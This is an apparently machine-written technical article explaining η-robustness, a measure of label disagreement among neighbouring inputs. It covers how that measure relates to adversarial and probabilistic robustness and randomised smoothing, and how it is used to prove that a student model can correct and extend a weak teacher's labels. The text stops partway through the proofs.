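# Adversarial robustness measured by label disagreement among neighbouring inputs

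## Background: local robustness, correctness and learning from imperfect labels

A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to that input and to the inputs close to it. Adversarial robustness, the strictest form, allows no exceptions among those neighbours. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) introduced a looser form, in which a classifier is η-robust at an input if at most a fraction η of the neighbours get a different label from that input. The paper aims to explain why a model that learns from imperfect labels, which may come from a crude rule or a weaker model, often becomes more accurate than the labels themselves. Its explanation links the model's correctness to its consistency across similar inputs, which anyone can check without knowing the right answers, but the link holds only under certain conditions.

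### Classifiers, neighbours and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a film review as "positive" or "negative". Each input has a true label, and the classifier's true error is the probability that its label differs from the true label on an input drawn at random from the source of the data. Researchers cannot compute this probability exactly, because it depends on the true label of every possible input. They estimate it on a test set, which is a sample of labelled inputs kept out of training.

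The neighbourhood of an input x, written N(x), is the set of inputs that the analyst counts as close to x. For images, N(x) is usually every image whose pixel values all lie within some small distance of the original's. For text, Lang and colleagues use the fluent paraphrases of x. Their theory requires only that x be a neighbour of x′ whenever x′ is a neighbour of x.

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong although it got the original right. The standard image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who altered a photograph of a panda to fool an image classifier called GoogLeNet. For each pixel value, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces, and shifted the value by 0.007 in that direction. This shift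 matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and a person cannot see it. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this result to illustrate the method.

The attack works because many tiny shifts add up. In a model that sums n weighted inputs, where the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so a classifier can give the right label to nearly all the neighbours of an image and still fail on one found by deliberate search. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference in networks that read handwritten digits. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training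 on randomly perturbed digits barely helped (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise), whereas training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

Text classifiers fail in a similar way. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes an enthusiastic film review that a classifier labelled positive with 93% confidence. Replacing words with near-synonyms, such as "incredible" with "astonishing" and "masterful" with "proficient", changed the label to negative with 58% confidence, although a human reader would still take the review as praise.

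Unlike this one, however, word swaps often change the meaning of a text. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attack methods on the language model BERT. Using human ratings of individual substitutions and a probability calculation, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. When the meaning changes, the true label may change too, so a classifier that switches labels may be correct. Any argument from neighbour agreement to correctness therefore has to assume that neighbours mostly share a true label.

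### Agreement, correctness and new inputs

Does the classifier agree with itself near x, giving x and its neighbours the same label? Is it right at x? Is it right on new inputs, which played no part in training? These are three separate questions, and the phrase "adversarial example" tends to blur the first two. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of the term in the literature. Write f for the classifier, y for the true label and x′ for a neighbour of x. Then x′ counts as an adversarial example under

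- prediction change, if f(x′) ≠ f(x), so that the classifier's label differs from its own label at x;
- corrupted instance, if f(x′) ≠ y(x), so that the label differs from the true label of the original;
- error region, if f(x′) ≠ y(x′), so that the label is wrong for the neighbour itself.

The altered panda satisfies all of these definitions, because GoogLeNet classified the original correctly and both photographs show a panda. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the definitions coincide only under those two conditions. If GoogLeNet had first labelled the panda a gibbon and a small shift had changed its output to "panda", the shift would count as a prediction change even though it corrected an error.

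Lang and colleagues base η-robustness on the neighbour disagreement rate, which is the probability that a random neighbour of x gets a different label from x. This rate measures only changes in prediction and does not use the true label.

A model's self-agreement is easy to check because one can compare its predictions with each other without needing labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which describes a method for testing language software, includes "invariance tests" that run on unlabelled data. The tester makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another, and checks whether the prediction changes. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) observe in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that one usually cannot measure robustness under the error-region definition, because nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs. Unlabelled text and images are plentiful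 and human labels are expensive, so a reliable way to infer correctness from self-agreement would be very valuable.

The inference requires further assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that a network which always makes the same wrong prediction passes a prediction-change test perfectly. For example, a classifier that labels every film review "negative" always gives neighbouring reviews the same label, but it is wrong on half of a balanced set of reviews.

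Published robustness scores mix agreement with correctness. The usual scores are clean accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports 93.6% and 75.28% for the most robust model in his comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The difference, about 18%, is the share of images that the model labels correctly at x but mislabels at some neighbour of x. The model is wrong at x on 6.4% of images, and neither score shows how often it gives the same wrong label across the whole neighbourhood. Those cases matter most to anyone who wants to use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy.

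Strong models do make steady mistakes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images generated from pairs that included a given classifier, its label matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the images were generated to produce disagreement, these figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs, which the same four classifiers label correctly 71% to 80% of the time. The results do show that training a classifier to resist small changes leaves large differences between its categories and human ones.

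### Teachers, students and the two effects to explain

Lang and colleagues study a student model that learns from imperfect labels given by a teacher. The teacher may be a set of hand-written rules or a language model, and its labels are called teacher labels or pseudolabels. It may decline to label some inputs. The inputs it labels, rightly or wrongly, are called covered, and the rest are uncovered.

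Their main example uses film reviews from IMDb and a very simple teacher. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. This rule covers 6% of the reviews. Lang and colleagues trained two kinds of student on the teacher's labels. One uses only which words a review contains. The other is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each student labels correctly, split by true label.

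| | Covered, negative | Covered, positive | Uncovered, negative | Uncovered, positive | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (two-word rule) | 89.5 | 67.1 | no label | no label | – |
| Student using words only | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| Student using SentenceBERT | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The words-only student learned only the rule, so it reproduces the teacher's mistakes on covered reviews and labels every uncovered review negative. We might expect a sufficiently flexible model to do this, since copying the teacher exactly gives the best possible score on the training task.

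The SentenceBERT student did better than its teacher, the rule, in two ways. It made fewer errors on covered negative reviews, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction, and it was also accurate on reviews for which it had no labels, which they call coverage expansion. There is no good evidence of correction on covered positive reviews, where the two-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (4.6 points). Overall, the student reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of model trained on true labels.

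Averaging cannot explain the correction, because the rule is deterministic and mislabels the same kind of review every time. If the wrong labels were random, a student that saw enough of them could average them out.

An example review from Lang and colleagues shows how neighbours might help. Its author hated the film and called watching it "an incredible burden", but the rule labels the review positive because of the word "incredible". The rule does not cover a paraphrase that drops the adjective, and it correctly labels another paraphrase, with "a horrible burden", negative. A student that gives all three versions the same label must disagree with the teacher on one of the two covered versions. It could label all three negative, which corrects the teacher's error and extends the teacher's correct label to the uncovered version, or label all three positive, which is equally consistent but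 wrong each time. Which outcome is more likely depends on how the teacher's correct and incorrect labels are distributed among neighbours, so the theory has to make assumptions about that distribution.

There are other explanations of the same effects. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) relates the strong student's gain to how far it departs from its weak teacher. The paper also mentions an explanation in which a "latent concept" passes from the teacher to the student. It presents these explanations as complementary to Lang and colleagues' account.

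### Two senses of "generalisation guarantee"

A guarantee about generalisation can concern data or labels. The first kind guarantees that a classifier which does well on its training sample will do nearly as well on new inputs from the same source. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap, and it can be large for robustness in particular. Wang and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues, who found that a classifier can reach 97% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images. Larger training samples normally narrow this kind of gap.

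In the label sense, the guarantee is that a student will have low error on the true labels if it fits the teacher's labels well and meets some further condition. More data does not correct the teacher's mistakes. Even with every covered review in existence, the two-word rule would still label the "incredible burden" review positive, and a student that matched the rule perfectly would repeat the mistake.

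Among covered negative film reviews, the rule is wrong about 11% of the time, and in the training run with the most disagreement the student departed from the rule on 12%. The student's error is about 1% if those departures include all of the rule's mistakes, and 23% if they all fall on reviews the rule labelled correctly. The amount of disagreement alone doesn't determine where in this range the error falls, so a label guarantee needs some reason for the disagreements to fall on the rule's mistakes. Lang and colleagues propose agreement among neighbours as that reason.

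Later papers have used local robustness for both purposes. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training…*, apply the theory of Lang and colleagues to software that outlines cell nuclei in brain images, and bound the student's error against true labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) studies models that score steps of biological reasoning, and uses a pointwise η-robust condition in a guarantee about the data. Because the two papers share vocabulary, their results are easy to confuse.

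### Where the idea came from

This line of work begins with co-training, which Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* to classify web pages. A page has two "views", the words on it and the words in links that point to it, and a classifier trained on one view supplies labels for a classifier trained on the other. For example, a link that reads "my advisor" suggests that the page behind it belongs to a professor. Their proof assumed that the two views are independent given the page's true category, which is seldom true of real pages. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition, expansion, which requires roughly that any set of examples connect to enough examples outside it. However, their proof required learners that are never "confident but wrong". Wei, Shen and colleagues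 (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, applied expansion to student networks that learn from a teacher model's predictions. An input and its neighbour serve as the two views, and some of the teacher's labels may be wrong, but they count an input as a failure if even one neighbour gets a different label. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022), by Lang and others, used the terms "coverage-expansion" and "pseudolabel-correction" for effects seen in experiments. Students show both effects in practice without any adversarial training, so a theory that required worst-case robustness did not fit them. In 2024, Lang and colleagues replaced the worst case with an average, so that every input may have some adversarial neighbours, provided that most inputs get the same label as most of their neighbours.

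## The definition of an η-robust point

Lang and colleagues write the neighbour disagreement rate of a classifier f at an input x as

r(f, x) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x) )

where x′ is a random neighbour and the bar means "given that". The random neighbour comes from the same source as the data, as if one kept drawing inputs until one of them fell in N(x), so common neighbours count for more than rare ones. If the neighbours on which f changes its label make up 7% of the probability in N(x), then r(f, x) = 0.07.

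The classifier f is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η, and the robust set R_η(f) contains every input where this holds. An input x with r(f, x) = 0.07 is in the robust set for η = 0.1 but not for η = 0.05.

The rate r is a probability over the neighbours of one input, whereas the size of R_η(f) is a probability over inputs. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that even worst-case robustness is probabilistic for a new random input, because nobody knows in advance whether that input has adversarial examples nearby.

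### What η = 0 leaves out

At η = 0 the definition allows no disagreement, and Lang and colleagues equate this case with adversarial robustness over N(x). The two match only if every neighbour has positive probability, because a neighbour with probability zero adds nothing to r, whatever its label. Lang and colleagues assume a discrete set of inputs, such as all lists of numbers up to a fixed precision, but some of those inputs may still never occur in the data. If no camera would ever produce the exact pixels of the altered panda, that image does not affect r, although an attacker can still use it.

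In a continuous space, each point has probability zero. Suppose f labels 0.3 "positive" and every other number between 0 and 1 "negative", and that neighbours lie within 0.1 of each other. At x = 0.25 the disagreement rate is 0, yet an attacker who can choose any neighbour can change the label by choosing 0.3. At 0.3 itself the rate is 1, but a random input has probability zero of being exactly 0.3, so the robust set still has probability 1.

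In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) describe the same gap in terms of a classifier's loss. The worst-case loss around x is the supremum, the smallest number that no neighbour's loss exceeds. Ignoring sets of neighbours with probability zero gives the essential supremum, which can be lower. Setting η to 0 therefore protects against a slightly weaker attacker than adversarial robustness does. They add that the best value achievable in training may be the same for both versions of the loss if the available classifiers are varied enough.

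### From average disagreement to the robust set

Write γ for the average of r(f, x) over random inputs. It is the probability that a random input and a random neighbour of that input get different labels, and Lang and colleagues call a classifier robust in the average case when γ is low. They use the following lemma to limit the share of inputs outside the robust set:

P( r(f, x) > η ) ≤ γ/η, for every η > 0.

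The lemma follows from Markov's inequality. Let p be the share of inputs whose disagreement rate exceeds η. These inputs contribute at least ηp to the average γ, and the remaining inputs contribute at least zero. So γ ≥ ηp, and dividing by η gives the lemma. The same argument works within any part of the data, such as the covered negative reviews, if γ is the average over that part.

The lemma holds for any classifier and any neighbourhood, but it is often loose because very different patterns of disagreement can have the same average. Suppose the inputs fall into large groups of equal size, and every input has its whole group as neighbours. If f splits one group in ten evenly between two labels and gives a single label to each of the others, then r is 0.5 on 10% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, so γ = 0.05. If f instead gives one label to about 2.6% of every group and another label to the rest,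 γ is again 0.05, but r exceeds 0.2 only on the 2.6%, where it is about 0.97. At η = 0.2 the lemma allows up to 25% of inputs outside the robust set, while the true share is 10% in the first case and about 2.6% in the second. When η is no larger than γ, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

### A worked example

Let inputs be uniform on [0, 1], let the true label change from "negative" to "positive" at 0.5, and let two inputs be neighbours if they lie within 0.1 of each other. Take the perfect classifier, which always gives the true label.

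An input more than 0.1 from the boundary has only neighbours on its own side, so its disagreement rate is 0. For an input at a distance t < 0.1 from the boundary, the neighbourhood is an interval of length 0.2, of which a piece of length 0.1 − t lies on the other side. Therefore

r(f, x) = (0.1 − t)/0.2.

The disagreement rate rises from 0 for inputs 0.1 away from the boundary to 0.5 for inputs on it. The average rate over that strip is 0.25, and the strips on both sides together hold 20% of the inputs, so γ = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes therefore gives different labels to the two inputs in 5% of random neighbour pairs, because their true labels differ.

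At η = 0.2, an input is outside the robust set if (0.1 − t)/0.2 > 0.2, which means t < 0.06. These inputs lie between 0.44 and 0.56, so their share is 0.12. The lemma's bound is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, about twice as much. For any η below 0.5, the true share is 0.2 − 0.4η. The ratio of the bound to the true share is smallest at η = 0.25, where the bound is 0.20 and the true share is 0.10. At η = 0.1, the bound is 0.50 and the true share is 0.16.

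### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

The analyst's choice of N can affect the disagreement rate as much as the classifier does. If neighbours in the example lie within w of each other instead of 0.1, then γ = w/2 for any w up to 0.25. Shrinking w from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts average disagreement from 5% to 0.5% without any change to f. A low disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart neighbours can be.

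Lang and colleagues allow any symmetric neighbourhood. They suggest paraphrases of x, or the inputs within a fixed distance of x in a learned representation (the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input). In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) instead link each training input to its ten nearest neighbours in such a representation. They penalise differences between the predicted probabilities of linked inputs, to make the model's confidence match how often it is right. These links need not be symmetric, because an isolated input may not be among the ten nearest to any of its own neighbours. To meet Lang and colleagues' condition, one would have to add the missing reverse links. Horowitz and Gal build the links only after the network has trained for a while, so that inputs close together in the representation have had time to become similar in meaning.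 They note that their penalty is lowest whenever neighbours agree, even if the shared prediction is wrong.

The distribution of neighbours matters too, even when N stays fixed. The table shows the same perfect classifier's disagreement rate at two inputs on either side of the boundary, using neighbours within 0.1 of each input.

| Where the inputs lie | How one draws neighbours | r at 0.45 | r at 0.55 |
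|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | From the data | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A quarter below 0.5 and three quarters above, uniform on each side | From the data | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Uniform, but with none between 0.45 and 0.55 | From the data | 0 | 0 |
| Any of these | By adding uniform noise of up to 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When most of the data lies above the boundary, inputs just below it have mostly "positive" neighbours, so at η = 0.2 the classifier is robust at 0.55 but not at 0.45. When the data leaves a gap around the boundary, neighbours drawn from the data no longer disagree in label, but neighbours made by adding noise still land in the gap, where their labels can disagree.

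The definition requires neighbours to be drawn from the data, which is rarely practical. A finite sample of film reviews, for example, may not contain any paraphrases of one another. Lang and colleagues therefore use a language model to generate paraphrases in their experiments, though such a model tends to produce some wordings more than others. The Markov lemma still holds for generated neighbours, provided that r and γ both refer to them. The proofs about teachers and students need more than this condition, because they weight each pair of neighbours by the product of the two inputs' probabilities in the data.

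If no neighbour is more than K times as likely in the data as under the generator, then the rate in the data is at most K times the rate measured on generated neighbours. In the second row of the table, neighbours of 0.45 on the "positive" side are twice as likely in the data as under uniform noise. So K = 2, and the rate in the data, 0.50, is exactly twice the 0.25 measured with noise. K is hard to determine for paraphrases because it requires the probability of each text in the data.

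### Estimating the rate by sampling

To estimate r(f, x), one draws n neighbours, runs f on each, and takes the fraction whose label differs from that of x. If 30 of 300 neighbours get a different label, the estimate is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.017.

Finding no disagreement does not prove that r is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent draws all agree with x is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 300 this chance falls to 5% at

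r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so 300 agreeing draws give a 95% upper limit near 1%. The limit is roughly 3/n, which means that lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws. No finite number of draws brings it to zero. Sampling can therefore support η-robustness for a positive η, but it cannot establish adversarial robustness.

Estimating a precise rate for every input takes a lot of computation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that plain sampling needed about 10,000 draws per image to converge for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used 100,000 draws per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for a larger ImageNet image.

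Han and colleagues replace most of this sampling with a formula. Suppose the neighbours of x are copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. If f separates two classes with a flat boundary at a distance d from x, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can change the label. That part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so

r(f, x) = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

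where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At d = σ the rate is about 0.16. For a neural network, Han and colleagues approximate the boundary near x by a flat one, which works well if the boundary curves little over the range of the noise. With more than two classes they also have to account for noise that crosses several boundaries at once, since adding up the separate probabilities would count it more than once.

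Estimating the average rate γ takes much less computation than estimating r at every input, because one neighbour per input is enough. If 300 random inputs each have the same label as one random neighbour, γ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. By the Markov lemma, at most about 5% of inputs then lie outside the robust set for η = 0.2, although the test does not identify which ones.

### Average-case and probabilistic robustness

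Other researchers have defined closely related quantities, often under similar names. Han and colleagues define "average-case robustness" as the probability that f keeps its label when noise is added to x, which equals 1 − r(f, x) if the neighbours are made with that noise. They average over the neighbours of a single input, whereas Lang and colleagues also average over inputs. Han and colleagues illustrate their measure with two inputs, where f gives the right label on 99% of the first input's surroundings and on 1% of the second's. Both inputs fail an adversarial test, but random noise will rarely cause an error near the first and will nearly always cause one near the second.

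Robey and colleagues compare each neighbour's label with the true label instead of f(x), so their test needs true labels, unlike the disagreement rate. In their definition of probabilistic robustness, an input passes at tolerance ρ if f mislabels at most a fraction ρ of its random perturbations. For an input that f labels correctly, this is the same as being η-robust with η = ρ and the same neighbours. The definitions differ when f mislabels the input. If f gives the same wrong label to x and all its neighbours, x is η-robust for every η but fails their test.

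Their experiments show how much random and worst-case robustness can differ. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, either at random or with an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. Their own training method draws random perturbations of each image and reduces the average loss over the worst few. The table gives percentages of test images.

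| Training method | Correct on the original image | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (the same type of attack) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

For the network in the last row, at least 87% of the images withstand 99% of random perturbations but still have an adversarial example within the allowed distance. Judged by its disagreement rate, such a network would look excellent despite its very poor accuracy under attack.

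The middle column combines agreement with correctness. Subtracting it from the column for original images gives roughly the share of images that a network labels correctly but is not 0.01-robust on. This share is 15.2% for standard training, 5.3% for the method of Robey and colleagues and 2.1% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained network is thus the most robust on the images it labels correctly. It scores below the network of Robey and colleagues in the middle column only because it labels fewer original images correctly.

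Adversarial training also did better in a larger comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covered 13 training methods, 229 models and seven image datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both probabilistic and adversarial robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. Those methods had higher accuracy on unaltered images and a smaller generalisation gap, but lower adversarial robustness.

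Robey and colleagues also prove that allowing even a few exceptions can change the problem. In their example, the inputs of two classes form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and perturbations are uniform in a ball. For any fixed ρ > 0 up to one half, the best linear classifier's failure rate on their test exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d. At ρ = 0 the excess does not shrink. As with the panda, random shifts mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose shifts that add up.

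All of these figures depend on the chosen noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness for a given distribution of perturbations, as one minus the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that the right distribution is rarely known in practice. They take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of allowed distributions, and prove that it is at least the adversarial robustness and at most the probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one point, the result equals adversarial robustness, because one of them puts it all on the worst neighbour. In tests on three image datasets, searching for an unfavourable distribution gave lower robustness estimates than using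 the usual fixed ones.

### Randomised smoothing

A low disagreement rate does not protect f against an attacker, but it can protect a different classifier built from f. Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed classifier g, which labels x by a vote: g(x) is the label that f gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. Let r be the disagreement rate of f at x for these noisy neighbours. If r is below 1/2, then f(x) wins the vote, so g(x) = f(x). Cohen and colleagues prove that g also gives this label to every input closer to x than

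σΦ⁻¹(1 − r),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. Suppose an attacker moves x by a vector of length s. Among all classifiers that label a share 1 − r of the noisy copies of x as f(x), the one that loses the most votes for f(x) has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(1 − r) from x. After the move, f(x) gets a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r) − s/σ) of this classifier's votes, which is more than half as long as s is below the stated radius. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves f(x) with 61% of the votes. No larger radius can be guaranteed without further information about f, because f might be this worst-case classifier.

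The guarantee covers g, not f. The original classifier f could give another label to a very thin layer of inputs right next to x, which would hardly affect the vote but which an attacker could find. An exception is a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, for which Cohen and colleagues show that g and f are identical and the radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

In practice, the radius is calculated from a sampled estimate of r. If 300 noisy copies all agree with x, the 95% upper limit on r is 0.0099, which gives a radius of about 1.16 at σ = 0.5. The radius grows slowly as more copies agree. Even if every copy agrees, a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence requires about 100,000 copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images. A change of length 1 could alter a hundred pixel values by 25 each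 on a scale of 0 to 255.

These noisy neighbours differ greatly from the neighbours in Lang and colleagues' definition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64. The noisy copies do not look like ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images to help it recognise them.

Smoothing also works with other distributions. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee, based on a distance between the noise distributions before and after an attack. The same reasoning applies to the uniform inputs on [0, 1] if the neighbourhoods stay within that interval. Moving an input by s replaces a fraction s/0.2 of its neighbours, so the share of votes against the original label can rise by at most that fraction. The vote cannot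 change while r + s/0.2 is below 1/2. At x = 0.42 the perfect classifier has r = 0.1, so the radius is 0.08, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at 0.5.

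## Proofs that robust regions can correct and extend imperfect labels

Randomised smoothing uses a low disagreement rate to protect a classifier against attack, while Lang and colleagues use it to show that a student's labels are mostly correct. Suppose the student mislabels an input the teacher left unlabelled and gives most of its neighbours the same label. If those neighbours share the input's true label, the student is wrong about them too, so it disagrees with the teacher wherever the teacher labels them correctly. Training on the teacher's labels keeps such disagreements rare, which limits how many of these mistakes the student can make.

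In the "incredible burden" example, a student that labels every version of the review positive must disagree with the rule on the "horrible burden" paraphrase. The proofs establish how often such disagreements must occur across whole regions of inputs.

### Regions and error rates

The theorems treat each true label separately. Take all the inputs with one true label, such as the negative reviews. Let T be the uncovered ones and S the covered ones, and divide S into S_good, which the teacher labels correctly, and S_bad, which it mislabels. The bounds use these shares:

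- α, the share of S that the teacher mislabels, which must lie between 0 and 1/2;
- d, the share of S on which the student f and the teacher give different labels;
- ρ_S and ρ_T, the shares of S and T on which f is not η-robust.

By the Markov lemma, ρ_S and ρ_T are at most γ/η, where γ is the average disagreement rate over the region in question.

These shares refer to the whole distribution of inputs, so a low d on the training sample is not enough. One can estimate the student's overall disagreement with the teacher without human labels, using covered inputs kept out of training. Estimating d for the negative reviews alone requires human labels to identify which reviews are negative. If negative reviews make up half of the covered inputs, their d is at most twice the overall disagreement.

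### Good and bad edges

Lang and colleagues represent the inputs as a graph with an edge between every two neighbours. The edge between x and x′ has the weight

w(x, x′) = P(x)P(x′).

At a given x, each edge's weight is proportional to the probability of the neighbour it leads to. The disagreement rate r(f, x) is therefore the share of the edge weight at x that leads to neighbours with a different label.

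An edge is good if f gives both ends the same label and bad otherwise. The labels need not be correct, so an edge between two reviews is good even if f gives both the same wrong label.

Let U be any set of inputs at which f is η-robust. At each of them, bad edges carry at most a fraction η of the edge weight. Adding up over U, good edges carry at least 1 − η of the total. Now write w(V, U) for the total weight of the edges between two sets V and U, N(U) for all the neighbours of inputs in U, and G(U) for the neighbours that at least one good edge connects to U. Then

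w(G(U), U) ≥ (1 − η) w(N(U), U).

The left side can exceed the weight of the good edges because an input in G(U) may also have bad edges to other members of U. This extra weight only makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

### Expansion

The lemma is about edge weight, whereas α and d are shares of inputs. A great deal of edge weight can lead to very few inputs, so the proofs also need an assumption about how widely the edges spread. Let A and B be two regions. A collection of subsets of B satisfies (c, q)-expansion from B to A if every set U in the collection with P(U | B) > q also has

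P(N(U) | A) ≥ c · P(U | B).

With c = 0.8, a set that makes up 20% of B must have neighbours that make up at least 16% of A. Sets no larger than q are exempt. Lang and colleagues state the condition with a strict inequality, but the proofs of the three bounds explained below also work with the slightly weaker "at least" used here.

The theorems need expansion only for sets of mistakes that a student can produce. The collection contains one such set for each classifier that the training method might choose, made up of that classifier's η-robust mistakes in T. Every subset of T cannot be expected to expand, since one subset consists of the uncovered reviews that have no covered paraphrases. A student whose mistakes depend on a review's meaning is unlikely to be wrong on exactly those reviews.

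Ordinary expansion is enough if f gives each robust input the same label as all its neighbours. If f may disagree across a small share of the edge weight, that share can lead to most of the neighbours. Suppose 90% of the edge weight at U leads to inputs that make up 5% of A, and the other 10% is spread over inputs that make up another 75% of A. The neighbours of U then make up 80% of A. If f disagrees with U across that 10% of the edge weight, the neighbours on which it agrees make up only 5% of A, and f can still be η-robust throughout U at η = 0.1.

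Robust expansion deals with this by assuming the worst. Define

size_η(U, A) = the smallest P(V | A) among all sets V with w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) w(N(U), U).

The quantity size_η(U, A) is the smallest share of A that U still reaches after losing neighbours that carry up to a fraction η of the edge weight. In the example, it is 5% at η = 0.1. A collection satisfies (c, q, η)-robust expansion if size_η(U, A) ≥ c · P(U | B) for every set U in it with P(U | B) > q. At η = 0, the condition is ordinary expansion.

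### The basic bound for uncovered inputs

Assume that the η-robust mistake sets in T satisfy (c, q, η)-robust expansion to S_good. Theorem B.3 of Lang and colleagues then gives

error of f on T ≤ ρ_T + max( q, d / (c(1 − α)) ).

For the proof, let U be the set of inputs in T where f is both wrong and η-robust. All other mistakes lie outside the robust set, so the error on T is at most P(U | T) + ρ_T. If P(U | T) ≤ q, the bound holds. The remaining case is P(U | T) > q, where U has to expand.

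1. By the lemma, G(U) carries at least 1 − η of the edge weight at U. It is therefore one of the sets V in the definition of size_η, so P(G(U) | S_good) ≥ size_η(U, S_good) ≥ c · P(U | T).
2. Take any x in both G(U) and S_good. A good edge joins it to some x′ in U, so f(x) = f(x′). Because f is wrong at x′, f(x′) differs from the true label of x′. That is also the true label of x, and the teacher gives x its true label. So f disagrees with the teacher at x.
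3. The student therefore disagrees with the teacher on at least a share c · P(U | T) of S_good. Since S_good makes up 1 − α of S, d ≥ c(1 − α) · P(U | T). Dividing by c(1 − α) gives the bound.

The second step shows why neighbours must share a true label. If x were a positive review and x′ a negative one, f could label both positive, be wrong at x′ and still agree with a correct teacher at x. The mistake would not affect d. The proof therefore counts only neighbours with the same true label. A paraphrase that reverses a review's meaning can still be its neighbour, but it contributes nothing to the expansion. It also adds to the total edge weight, which reduces the useful neighbours' share.

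Suppose that f gives different labels to 1% of random neighbour pairs that start in T, so γ = 0.01, and let η = 0.2. The Markov lemma gives ρ_T ≤ 0.05. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of covered inputs, the teacher mislabels 10% of them, c = 0.8 and q is small, then

error on T ≤ 0.05 + 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05 + 0.139 ≈ 0.19.

The student labels at least 81% of the uncovered inputs correctly, although it saw no labels for any of them.

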